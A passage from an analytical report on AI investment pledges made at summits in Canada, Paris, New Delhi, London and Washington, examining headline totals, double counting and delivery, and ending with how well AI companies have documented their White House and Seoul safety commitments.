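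These total about C$72 billion, a seventh of the C$500 billion headline figure. The most specific promise, the public money for the mine, is also the smallest. Bell's plan alone equals more than a tenth of the headline figure, so one company's decision could noticeably change the delivery ratio for the whole summit.

The items are also delivered in different ways. Bell can deliver by building data centres, but Radical Ventures first has to raise its fund and then find companies to invest in. Some of the money could be counted twice if the public bank invests in a fund that has announced its own total. The government also said that participants managed more than US$100 trillion in assets. They manage that money for clients worldwide and had not promised it to Canada.

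The government had a reason to count investment promises generously. When it announced the summit in April, it was already aiming to "catalyse" C$1 trillion of total investment over five years, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. If it counts every summit promise towards that goal, it is almost halfway there, even though Bell, for example, has not yet built its promised data centres.

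## The €109 billion announced at the Paris AI summit

On 9 February 2025, the evening before the Paris summit opened, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. This is the best-known figure from an AI summit and, like Canada's total, it combines companies' building plans, money that investors might spend and some public money. By late 2026, the company behind €10 billion of it had abandoned its project, and another investor had raised its plan by the same amount. The largest project, an Emirati-backed campus south-east of Paris, had a grid agreement and a first construction contract.

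### What the total contained

In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron described the full €109 billion as private investment "confirmed" at the summit. France's state auditors, the Cour des comptes, used the more accurate word "announced" in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), and added that most of the money was meant for data centres.

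Reporters pieced the total together from individual pledges. The pledges known that Sunday came to as much as €83 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Macron unveils $112B AI investment package, France's answer to US' Stargate*. That figure counts the United Arab Emirates' pledge of €30–50 billion as €50 billion. At €30 billion, the same pledges come to €63 billion.

Gabriel Stargardter of Reuters listed several more. The table below combines the two lists. The strict count uses the low end of the Emirati range and leaves out public money, earlier pledges and money not clearly meant for France.

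| Investor | Highest count | Strict count | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, including the fund MGX | €50bn | €30bn | The pledge was a range |
| Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | €20bn | €20bn | |
| Bpifrance | €10bn | €0 | It is a state bank |
| Fluidstack, an AI cloud company | €10bn | €10bn | |
| Digital Realty, a data centre owner | €6bn | €6bn | |
| Amazon | €6bn | €4.8bn | It had pledged €1.2bn in May 2024 |
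| Apollo, an asset manager | €4.8bn | €0 | The money may not all be for France |
| Iliad, a French telecoms company | €3bn | €3bn | |
| Equinix, a data centre company | €0.6bn | €0.6bn | |
| Total | €110.4bn | €74.4bn | |

The highest count is close to €109 billion, but the government can't have reached its figure in exactly this way, because the French AI company Mistral also promised several billion euros and Macron also named Orange and Thales as investors. The government therefore probably counted some of the listed pledges at less than their maximum. It is unlikely to have done so for the Emirates' pledge, because counting that pledge at €30 billion lowers even the highest count to about €90 billion.

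The total may also include some money twice. Bpifrance and Mistral are partners in the Emirati campus, so if its €50 billion cost includes their shares, adding their own pledges counts those shares again.

The total covers many years. Amazon's plan runs to 2031 and Brookfield's to 2030, according to Managers, a Tunisian business magazine. Macron spoke only of "the years to come", and without an end date for the whole sum, nobody can say when it is overdue. Spread evenly over 2025 to 2030, €109 billion would be about €18 billion a year.

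### Fluidstack abandons its project

Fluidstack signed a memorandum of understanding with two French ministers to build one of the world's largest AI supercomputers. The first phase was to cost €10 billion and start operating in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*.

News broke in March 2026 that Fluidstack had given up its planned one-gigawatt data centre at Bosquel in northern France, although local authorities had already selected the project for the site. It had also left a second project, south of Paris, that was linked to Mistral. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company was turning to the United States after winning several larger contracts.

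The authorities reopened the site to other bidders, and by June the Japanese investment group SoftBank planned to build there. A SoftBank data centre would not count towards the original pledge, just as Microsoft's on Foxconn's land in Wisconsin does not count towards Foxconn's. Both the €109 billion announced in 2025 and the €93 billion that the government announced in June 2026 include the Bosquel site, so adding the two figures counts it twice.

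### The MGX campus at Fouju

The Emirati pledge is the largest part of the total, and its main project is the campus in the village of Fouju. MGX is developing the campus with Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Emirates pledge €30–50bn for a one-gigawatt campus |
| May 2025 | The partners present a first phase of €8.5bn |
| October–November 2025 | Public consultation on about a dozen data centres |
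| January 2026 | Agreement with the grid operator RTE on a fast-track connection |
| April–May 2026 | Public inquiry, required before the first three data centres can get a building permit |
| June 2026 | Construction contract worth over €120m for a substation and shared infrastructure |
| 2028 | First phase due for completion |

The consultation dates come from the French commission for public debate (CNDP, 2026), and the inquiry dates come from the local authority's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, 2026). Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026) describes the contract, which went to a consortium led by the French builder Eiffage.

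This is real progress, and the contract is a firm commitment. But the contract equals only 1.4% of the first phase and 0.2% of €50 billion. These percentages are a minimum, because the partners may have larger contracts they haven't published.

On 1 June 2026, Business France (2026), the government's investment agency, described the campus as "currently under construction". The public inquiry had closed only two days earlier, so the first three data centres could hardly have had their permit yet, and any work on the site was presumably preparatory.

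On the same day, MGX and Bpifrance announced an expansion to as much as three gigawatts across France, including a second site that would cost about €7.5 billion. Together, the second site and the first phase at Fouju amount to €16 billion of reasonably specific plans, which is 53% of the low end of the Emirati range and 32% of the high end. It is unclear whether the second site adds to the original pledge or fulfils part of it.

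Local opposition could still delay the work. The regional environment authority called the project's scale "extraordinary", and about 100 people held a protest picnic in May, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. The plans include 613 backup generators. Fouju's mayor supports the project, which he expects to bring in millions of euros a year for a village with an annual budget of €650,000.

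### Brookfield raises its plan to €30 billion

Brookfield pledged €20 billion, including €15 billion for data centres. In June 2026 it raised its plan to "up to" €30 billion, split between a site near Cambrai that it had already announced and a new one at Escaudain, also in northern France. Data4, a data centre company that Brookfield bought in 2023, will develop the Escaudain site.

Data4 had already unveiled the new site at the end of 2025 and put its cost at €5 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*. That is half of Brookfield's €10 billion increase. The other €5 billion could be for Cambrai, or Brookfield may be counting equipment at Escaudain that Data4 leaves out.

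What an investor counts makes a large difference to these totals, as the cost per gigawatt of power shows.

| Project | Announced investment | Capacity | Investment per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data4, Escaudain | €5bn | 0.7 GW | €7bn |
| Verne and Ardian, Paris region | Up to €5bn | 0.5 GW | €10bn |
| SoftBank, three northern sites | €45bn | 3.1 GW | €15bn |
| Nebius, Béthune | Over €8bn | 0.24 GW | €33bn |
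| MGX and partners, Fouju | €50bn | 1.4 GW | €36bn |

Buildings and power equipment are unlikely to cost five times as much at Fouju as at Escaudain. Most likely, some totals include the chips and servers, while others exclude them because the customer buys them. Data4 rents out space in data centres, whereas Nebius sells computing power and has to buy the chips itself.

This affects how much France benefits, because much of the money for chips will probably go abroad. Bloomberg's *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026) predicts that the French data centres will rely on American chips. A tracker can compare the projects more fairly by recording gigawatts in operation as well as euros.

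Brookfield's increase equals the €10 billion that Fluidstack dropped, so adding the plans together would still give €109 billion and hide the loss. If each investor is counted only up to its original pledge, as in the stricter calculation for the Syria donors, at most €99 billion, or 91%, can still arrive. Reaching that total would require Brookfield to invest its original €20 billion and the Emirates to invest the full €50 billion.

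### The same investments at later summits

Since 2018 the French government has held an annual summit called Choose France, where foreign companies announce investments in all industries. In May 2025, three months after the AI summit, companies announced €37 billion there. About €17 billion of this had already been announced at the AI summit, so about €20 billion was new.

When a company announces a project at two events, people can easily attribute it to either. Clemessy describes the Fouju campus as a commitment from Choose France 2025, although the Emirati money was already in Macron's €109 billion. Managers lists the property company Prologis among the February investors, and Prologis presented four data centres worth €6.4 billion in May, according to Real Asset Insight's *Prologis to build €6.4bn data centres in France in major logistics push* (2025).

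In November 2025 the government held another edition, this time for French companies. Élysée's *Un Sommet pour l'investissement en France* (2025), the presidency's press kit, lists 151 investments worth €30.4 billion, 121 of which it says companies had already announced. The 30 new ones were worth nearly €10 billion, so 20% of the investments and about a third of the money were new. Few governments are this open about repeats, although the headline figure alone does not show them.

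One of the larger items was a data centre worth about €4 billion that Opcore, Iliad's data centre business, planned at a former power station in Montereau. At that point Opcore had only entered exclusive negotiations for the site. The €4 billion may include some of the €3 billion that Iliad had pledged in February.

| Event | Headline figure | Known to be old | New at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | €109bn | €1.2bn | €108bn |
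| Choose France, May 2025 | €37bn | About €17bn | €20bn |
| French edition, November 2025 | €30bn | Over €20bn | €10bn |
| Choose France, June 2026 | €93bn | Not stated | €93bn |
| Total | €269bn | Over €38bn | €231bn |

Even the €231 billion is too high for AI, because the last three events included other industries, such as medicines and furniture. It also includes Fluidstack's abandoned €10 billion.

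The official totals for Choose France include money that was announced more than once. France Diplomatie (2025) put the total for 2018 to 2024 at €46.9 billion. A year later, Business France added €40.8 billion for 2025, slightly more than the figure announced at the time, bringing the total to €88 billion. Its English edition lists these sums under the French heading "montants investis" (amounts invested), but they are amounts announced.

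### What the €93 billion counts

The Choose France summit of June 2026 produced 71 announcements worth a record €93 billion. Nearly half of that was SoftBank's €45 billion for 3.1 gigawatts of AI data centres at Dunkirk, Bosquel and Bouchain by 2031. This is part of SoftBank's promise of "up to" €75 billion for five gigawatts, with the rest for other sites across the country.

Business France doesn't break down the €93 billion, but the amounts it gives for individual companies show which version of each pledge it must have used.

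| Announcement | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | €45bn | €75bn |
| Brookfield | €10bn (the increase) | €30bn (the whole plan) |
| Nebius | €8bn | €8bn |
| MGX and Bpifrance, second site | €7.5bn | €7.5bn |
| Verne and Ardian | €5bn | €5bn |
| Phoenix Group, an Emirati company | €0.1bn | €4bn |
| Other AI announcements | €3.1bn | €3.3bn |
| Total | €78.7bn | €132.8bn |

The €93 billion total must include SoftBank at €45 billion and Brookfield at €10 billion, which leaves €10–14 billion for all other industries. Counting SoftBank at €75 billion would bring the AI announcements alone to at least €108.7 billion, and counting Brookfield at its full €30 billion would bring them to at least €98.7 billion. Business France was stricter than many of the headlines. Adding SoftBank's €75 billion to the €93 billion counts €45 billion twice.

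Some smaller items are valued loosely. Databricks, an American software company, counts €258 million for staff, training and business development, which are largely ordinary business costs. Salesforce's plan for France grew from $3.5 billion to $5.5 billion, and Business France lists the increase as €2 billion, although $2 billion was worth about €1.7 billion at the time.

The bigger risk is that so much of the investment depends on one company, SoftBank. Bloomberg describes its ability to finance its many AI promises as an "unknown", and notes that its three northern sites would need nearly twice the output of France's most modern nuclear plant. If SoftBank built none of the three, at most 52% of the €93 billion could arrive.

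Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, is much closer to delivering. It is converting a former tyre factory in Béthune into a data centre, which it plans to open in late 2026. Mestayer (2026), in *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center*, reported that the company raised another €250 million for the site in October. That is only 3% of the planned €8 billion, but lenders or investors have provided it for a specific building with a planned opening date.

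### Why a secured site is not an investment

Business France's press kit for the June summit also contains the government's main claim of progress. It reports that 11 of the 13 companies that had announced data centre plans at the AI summit and Choose France 2025 had "secured at least one site" a year later. That is a success rate of 85%, far above the rates for most of the business summits discussed earlier.

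But a company gets a site well before it makes its final investment decision, so it can still drop the project cheaply. If Business France had done this count in January 2026, it could have counted Fluidstack as a success.

Like Gujarat's count of memoranda, the measure also leaves out the amounts of money. A company that planned four data centres counts as a success once it has land for one. The 85% therefore shows that most of the companies were still interested, but not how much of the money will arrive.

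The electricity figures are harder to interpret. On one page, Business France reports that developers have secured 6 gigawatts for data centres, but four pages later it gives the figure as 15 gigawatts. The larger figure may cover more companies, since the government was helping 56 by then, or it may include earlier stages of the application process. Neither passage explains the difference.

The five sites on the government's fast-track connection scheme, including Fouju, Bosquel and Escaudain, have a combined initial capacity of 3.8 gigawatts. RTE had confirmed the first connection, for Fouju, in January. A signed connection agreement is stronger evidence than a secured site, so a count of agreements would have been more useful than either total.

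The government can fairly reply that it is too early to expect much spending. Even under the fast-track scheme, connecting a site to the grid takes three or four years, so most of these data centres will get power in 2028 or 2029. Parliament also passed a law in May 2026 that lets large data centres skip some planning procedures.

A change of government could affect the projects before they get power. Macron can't run again in 2027, and Bloomberg quotes an economist who expects many of his likely successors to reject his legacy. The far-right National Rally has backed faster construction of data centres, though investors are unsure how it would treat them in office. A technology project has also stalled in France before, when a chip investment planned by the American company GlobalFoundries never progressed despite substantial public subsidies.

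### Current AI and the EU's €200 billion

The Paris summit also produced pledges of $400 million from governments, charities and companies for Current AI, a new foundation for AI in the public interest, which hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The Cour des comptes lists the foundation's creation among the summit's results, but that does not show whether its backers have paid. It is unclear how much of the $400 million was new money, or how much had been paid by late 2026. The foundation's audited accounts would be the best proof of payment.

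On the second day of the summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI across Europe. A group of companies and investors had said they would invest about €150 billion of this, and the EU would add the other €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres built with public and private money.

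Little of the €200 billion was new public money. The Commission said that its first contributions would come from existing programmes, such as its research fund Horizon Europe, so, like diverted climate aid, they are not additional. The private €150 billion could also overlap with the French total, because both could count the same data centres in France. It is unclear how much of the money for InvestAI or Current AI was under contract or paid by late 2026, so neither promise has a delivery ratio yet.

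Payments under France's own AI programme are better documented, because the Cour des comptes audited it. For 2023 to 2025, the government budgeted €1.1 billion, a third less than it had first announced. By the end of June 2025, with six months of the programme left, it had spent 35% of that budget, or about 23% of the amount first announced. The auditors blamed the low spending on the slow start of most of the schemes.

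A small scheme that helps companies adopt AI had a similar history. The government planned €25 million for it, cut this to €10 million in 2023, and had paid out €7.5 million by June 2025, which is 75% of the revised budget and 30% of the original.

Business France nevertheless reported in June 2026 that the state had "already invested" more than €2.5 billion in AI through its main investment plan. The auditors' figures for 2018 to 2025 total €2.4 billion, including money the government had budgeted but not yet spent. Unless spending rose sharply in the following year, the €2.5 billion probably also includes unspent money.

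## AI investment pledges of 2026 in New Delhi, London and Washington

Most AI pledges announced in 2026 are too recent to judge, because companies have until the 2030s to spend much of the money. Two British projects announced in 2025 are further along, but OpenAI has paused one, and the other has lost its only publicly announced customer.

| Pledge | Announced | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
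| Reliance, $110bn for AI infrastructure in India | February 2026 | About 2033 | Too young to judge |
| Adani, $100bn for data centres | February 2026 | 2035 | Too young to judge |
| Indian government, 20,000 more AI chips | February 2026 | Spring 2026 | Due, installation unconfirmed |
| OpenAI and partners, Stargate UK | September 2025 | First chips by March 2026 | Missed, then paused |
| Nscale, Loughton data centre | September 2025 | Early 2027 | Not yet due, but grid power is years away |
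| AMD and Nebius, £3.7bn in Britain | June 2026 | 2031 for AMD's share | Too young to judge |
| Eleven companies, $2.4bn of AI tools and credits | October 2026 | 2031 for Nvidia's share | Too young to judge |

Only the New Delhi pledges come from the official series of AI summits. Companies made the June pledges at a London technology conference and the October ones at a White House event.

### Why New Delhi has so many totals

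Reported totals for the New Delhi summit run from $200 billion to $360 billion. The lowest began with India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who said on the second day that the country hoped to attract as much as $200 billion for data centres over the next few years. That figure included plans that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had announced before the summit, according to *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026). By the end of the week, Vaishnaw expected over $200 billion within two years, for "deep tech" as well as AI, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

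In March the government put the pledges at $240 billion. The amounts in Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026), which reports the official statement, add up to the same total.

| Promise | Amount | Period | In the $240bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio | $110bn | Seven years | Yes |
| Adani | $100bn | By 2035 | Yes |
| Google, AI hub in Visakhapatnam | $15bn | Five years | Yes, though announced in October 2025 |
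| Lightspeed, a venture capital firm | $10bn | Not stated | Yes |
| General Catalyst, a venture capital firm | $5bn | Five years | Yes |
| Microsoft, the whole Global South | $50bn | By 2030 | No |
| Amazon, India | $35bn | By 2030 | No, announced before the summit |
| Microsoft, India | $17.5bn | Four years | No, announced in December 2025 |

Excluding Google's hub, at most $225 billion of the official total was new. Adding Amazon's plan and Microsoft's $50 billion to the official total gives $325 billion. Adding Microsoft's Indian plan separately gives about $343 billion, although the $50 billion may already include that plan. Reaching $360 billion would require adding more, such as money that companies hope others will invest alongside them.

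Microsoft's $50 billion fits especially poorly in a total for India because it covers many other countries. The company also said only that it was "on pace" to invest that much, which sounds more like a progress report than a new promise.

Reliance and Adani account for 88% of the $240 billion, so how much of it is delivered depends mostly on these two conglomerates. Reliance's pledge averages $15.7 billion a year, and Adani's averages about $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2035.

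These rates make the minister's two-year forecast look far too high. If every company with a plan for India spent evenly over its stated period, the total after two years would be about $82 billion. If Lightspeed also spent its entire $10 billion in that time, the total would be $92 billion, still less than half of $200 billion. Even that may be too high, since most of the spending on a data centre comes late.

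Whether the two groups can afford their plans depends on their cash flow and how much they already spend on refineries, phone networks, ports and power plants. A group whose operating cash already goes to existing projects has to borrow, sell shares or cut something else. The annual accounts will help show whether the pledged money is additional. It probably is if Reliance's capital expenditure rises by something like $15 billion a year. If Reliance builds data centres while its total spending stays flat, it has diverted money from other projects or relabelled some of them.

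It is unclear how much of either plan was under contract, financed or built by late 2026. Some smaller deals from the summit week were more specific. The investment firm Blackstone led a $600 million share purchase in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud company. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a data centre business owned by the Indian IT company TCS, which makes the business's data centres easier to finance as long as OpenAI remains a customer.

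India's pledge of more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, is easier to check. The government said it had already "provisioned" more than 38,000 for a shared computing facility and would add 20,000 "in the coming weeks". It is unclear whether it had installed the additional GPUs by late 2026. A count of more than 58,000 GPUs in use by researchers and companies would show that it had, but a count of GPUs "provisioned" might not, since that could include chips that suppliers have only agreed to provide.

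### OpenAI pauses Stargate UK

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced Stargate UK, a data centre project. They planned up to 8,000 GPUs in north-east England by the end of March 2026, and possibly 31,000 later. The project was part of a £31 billion package of technology investments, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026).

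OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April, nine days after the first deadline. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that the company said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. The regulatory concern was mainly copyright rules for AI. Industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

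These obstacles are real, but British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, so its price can't fully explain why the company changed its mind. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI was cutting back ambitious spending plans before listing its shares. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the British government, told Computer Weekly that the decision looked more like a calculated pause than a sudden setback. The companies had also worded their plans conditionally from the start, promising "up to" 8,000 chips, which set no minimum.

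OpenAI gave no date for resuming Stargate UK, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). The British technology ministry responded that it was still working with the company (The National, *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs*, 2026). In July the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited one of the main sites before announcing the project. Nobody had applied for planning permission or started building at Cobalt Park, the primary site.

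### Loughton loses its customer

Nscale also planned to build a £2 billion data centre of its own at Loughton, north-east of London, and to have 23,040 GPUs running there by early 2027. When a *Guardian* reporter visited in March 2026, the site was in use as a scaffolding yard.

In early October, news emerged that the site would wait years for enough electricity (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*). Two weeks later Microsoft withdrew. It was the only customer Nscale had publicly announced (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). Nscale says it remains committed to the site, but grid power may not arrive until the 2030s (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). Unless Nscale finds another source of power, it will almost certainly miss its date.

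Nscale has done better elsewhere. It invested €695 million in Portugal to supply 66,000 GPUs to a Microsoft campus, and it is going ahead with a smaller British project of up to 14 megawatts at three existing BT sites. This suggests that the location matters at least as much as the company. A forecast based only on Nscale's record would not account for whether a site already has power.

The British government did little to check these plans. It issued a press release about an unsigned £1.9 billion contract with Nscale. The technology ministry admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". An earlier official figure, £14 billion of private investment cited in January 2025, also relied on companies' own reports.

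### The £20 billion that nobody had promised

Britain also keeps a total for its AI Growth Zones, areas where the government promises data centre developers faster planning decisions and better access to power. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* describes £28.2 billion of "prospective" investment in five zones by January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), a minister told Parliament in May that investors had "committed" over £28 billion to the zones, which made nearly the same amount sound much firmer.

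The government had announced up to £20 billion for the zone in north-east England. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the technology ministry, answering a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, said this was an estimate of the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. If the £28.2 billion in supposed commitments includes the full £20 billion, 71% of it is an estimate of need rather than committed money.

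The zone also seems to have added few projects. Ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the government created the zone, and no others were planned. The figure of 5,000 promised jobs came from the developer, and the ministry later scaled it down to get 3,400 jobs for a zone in Scotland.

Neither the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption nor EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised on its report *Zoned Out*, is neutral. The report calls for a pause on new AI data centres. But the ministry itself made the admissions about the £20 billion and the jobs, and it had no reason to make its own figures look worse.

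Planning data from other AI Growth Zones is mixed. South Oxfordshire, which includes the first zone, granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, compared with five in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. This suggests that the zone had not yet produced a rush of projects, but it is weak evidence about the amount of investment because one permission can cover a very large data centre.

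### AMD and Nebius in June 2026

At London Tech Week in June 2026, the chipmaker AMD promised "up to" £2 billion over five years, and the cloud company Nebius promised about £1.7 billion. Both pledges are too recent to judge, but Nebius's will be easier to check.

The company plans three installations of Nvidia chips with a combined capacity of 65 megawatts, according to *AMD, Nebius and Starmer pour billions into UK AI at LTW* (Dina, 2026). The pledge works out to about £26 billion, or roughly €30 billion, per gigawatt, close to the €33 billion per gigawatt of its French project. The British figure therefore probably includes chips as well as buildings. Anyone can check on the pledge by counting the megawatts in operation, without seeing the company's accounts.

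AMD's pledge averages at most £400 million a year and covers high-performance computing with two universities and stakes in British startups. If AMD supplies its own chips to the universities, the total will also depend on the price it sets for them. A startup receives money from AMD's share purchases only if the shares are newly issued, because payment for existing shares goes to the investor who sells them.

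The UK government announced £400 million of its own money to buy AI chips. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) gives a figure of £1.1 billion for the chip industry. That figure may include the £400 million, so adding the two risks double counting.

### What $2.4 billion of AI credits is worth

On 8 October 2026, the White House announced that 11 companies and other partners would give $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium supporting the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science with AI. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

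These five shares add up to $2 billion. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the full $2.4 billion to the five companies, but the other $0.4 billion presumably comes from the remaining six partners. Nvidia will spread its share over five years and across university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government.

A computing credit lets its holder use a company's machines or AI models up to a stated value without paying. A promise of such credits is a pledge in kind, meaning one of goods or services instead of money. Its headline figure depends on the price the company uses to value the credits. The company may use its list price, although large customers often pay less and providing the service costs less still.

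Suppose a company gives scientists $100 million of credits at list price, and they use 60% before the credits expire. A large customer would have got a 30% discount, and providing the service costs the company 40% of the list price.

| What one counts | Value |
|---|---|
| All the credits, at list price | $100m |
| The credits that scientists used, at list price | $60m |
| What a large customer would have paid for that use | $42m |
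| What it cost the company to provide | $24m |

If the company turned away paying customers to serve the scientists, it gave up about $42 million. If its machines would otherwise have stood idle, it gave up less than $24 million, because it had already bought the hardware. AI software can cost even less to give away, since adding a user to an existing program costs little. A pledge can therefore cost the giver far less than the announced sum, just as a loan's grant equivalent can be far less than its face value.

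List price is a fair measure, though, when a laboratory would otherwise have bought the same computing at that price, because the laboratory saves the full amount. A laboratory that would never have paid so much benefits less, but it may still do research it couldn't otherwise have afforded.

Issuing credits also doesn't guarantee that machines will be available. The companies sell the same machine time to paying customers, and it was unclear in October how they would reserve any of it for scientists. If the machines are busy, the credits may expire unused.

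This pledge would become a firm commitment with a signed agreement that states the amount of computing, the recipients and the expiry date. Credits in researchers' accounts would count as disbursement. The best measure of delivery would be the hours of computing scientists had used on each type of chip, because changes in list prices don't affect it. For AI models priced by the amount of text, the equivalent is the amount of text each model processed.

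The companies' $2.4 billion should be kept separate from the more than $5 billion of public money that federal agencies committed to the Genesis Mission in July (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Some company contributions may overlap, because large teams applying for one set of Genesis Mission grants had to include an industry partner. If a company gives its own team computing time and counts it towards the $2.4 billion, the same contribution could appear in two places.

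### Late power and expensive money

Power delays can hold back most of the spending on a data centre, because the owner has little reason to buy chips before it can switch them on. Suppose a £2 billion data centre needs £600 million for buildings and equipment and £1.4 billion for chips. If the building is ready in 2027 but has no power until 2031, the delivery ratio may stay at 30% for four years and then rise quickly to 100%.

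But waiting for electricity can end a project. Microsoft left the Loughton data center project over electricity delays, as Patrizio (2026) reports in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*. Without a publicly announced customer, Nscale may find it harder to borrow for the site, even if the power arrives.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is a risk mainly for companies that need outside money. If a company's share price falls by 25%, it has to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. Lenders may also demand higher interest or require owners to put in more of their own money. Nscale and Nebius are more exposed than Google or Microsoft, which can pay for much of their construction from profits. Reliance and Adani have large existing businesses, but would also need outside money if their AI plans cost more than those businesses can fund.

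Rich companies may still cancel projects if they too come to expect less demand for AI. But cancellations could free up grid connections and chips, so some of the remaining projects might finish sooner.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April, months before the fall in share prices, and Microsoft's reported reason for leaving Loughton was electricity. These British setbacks are therefore not evidence that the fall has stopped projects. The fall's effect on the 2026 pledges will be easier to see in 2027, when companies have to raise money for the next stage of construction.

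## Whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

Outsiders can usually see how much of a promised data centre has been built, but they mostly have to rely on what a company publishes to check its promises about AI safety. By the end of 2024, 16 companies had published evidence for about half of what they had promised the White House. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had published a safety framework by December 2025. These frameworks leave most of the difficult decisions to the companies, and Anthropic has since dropped one of the strongest promises in its framework.

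### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary promises to the US government. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have testers attack their models to find flaws, known as red-teaming, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

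Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by 31 December 2024. The researchers used the wording of the eight promises to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The two scorers agreed 76% of the time. This is only moderate agreement, because they would have agreed about half the time if each had said yes at random to 53% of the questions, the share of yes answers in the final scores. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vaguely worded promises, such as one to "protect children" that didn't explain what this required.

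The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
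| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for model weights, 23% and 17%, because it scores Palantir, a data analysis company, inconsistently. Palantir has full marks in the detailed scores, which average 23%, but the text lists it among the companies that scored zero. Changing its score to zero lowers the model weights average to 17% and the overall average by less than one percentage point.

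A score of zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything. A company with excellent security might say nothing about it, since the details could help thieves, so the score for securing model weights probably understates what companies do. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, so total secrecy isn't necessary.

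The Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks but has not published the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A study that relied on public evidence would give DeepSeek no credit for those tests.

Other choices by Wang and colleagues raised the scores. Eight of the 16 companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, even though they made no models that generate either. Without those 32 points, the average falls from 53% to 50%. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got one for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers also used only the companies'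 own documents, so outsiders may not have confirmed the claims.

The 53% is therefore the share of indicators that companies had publicly documented. The share they had met could be higher or lower.

Some of the zeros may be for things the company never promised to do. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. A company that stayed behind the leaders could have signed without having to red-team anything. The version for the September signatories instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, which is a sensible reading of the promises' purpose but stricter than the original text.

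Companies tend to judge themselves more generously. Meta claimed it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce, a business software company, cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say whether these covered its AI systems.

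### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are more specific than the White House promises and focus on severe risks. The table lists the main clauses, most of which Zhang and colleagues quote, and the evidence that would show a company had kept them.

| What the company promised | Evidence | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| To assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Test reports dated before the release | Whether to test during training |
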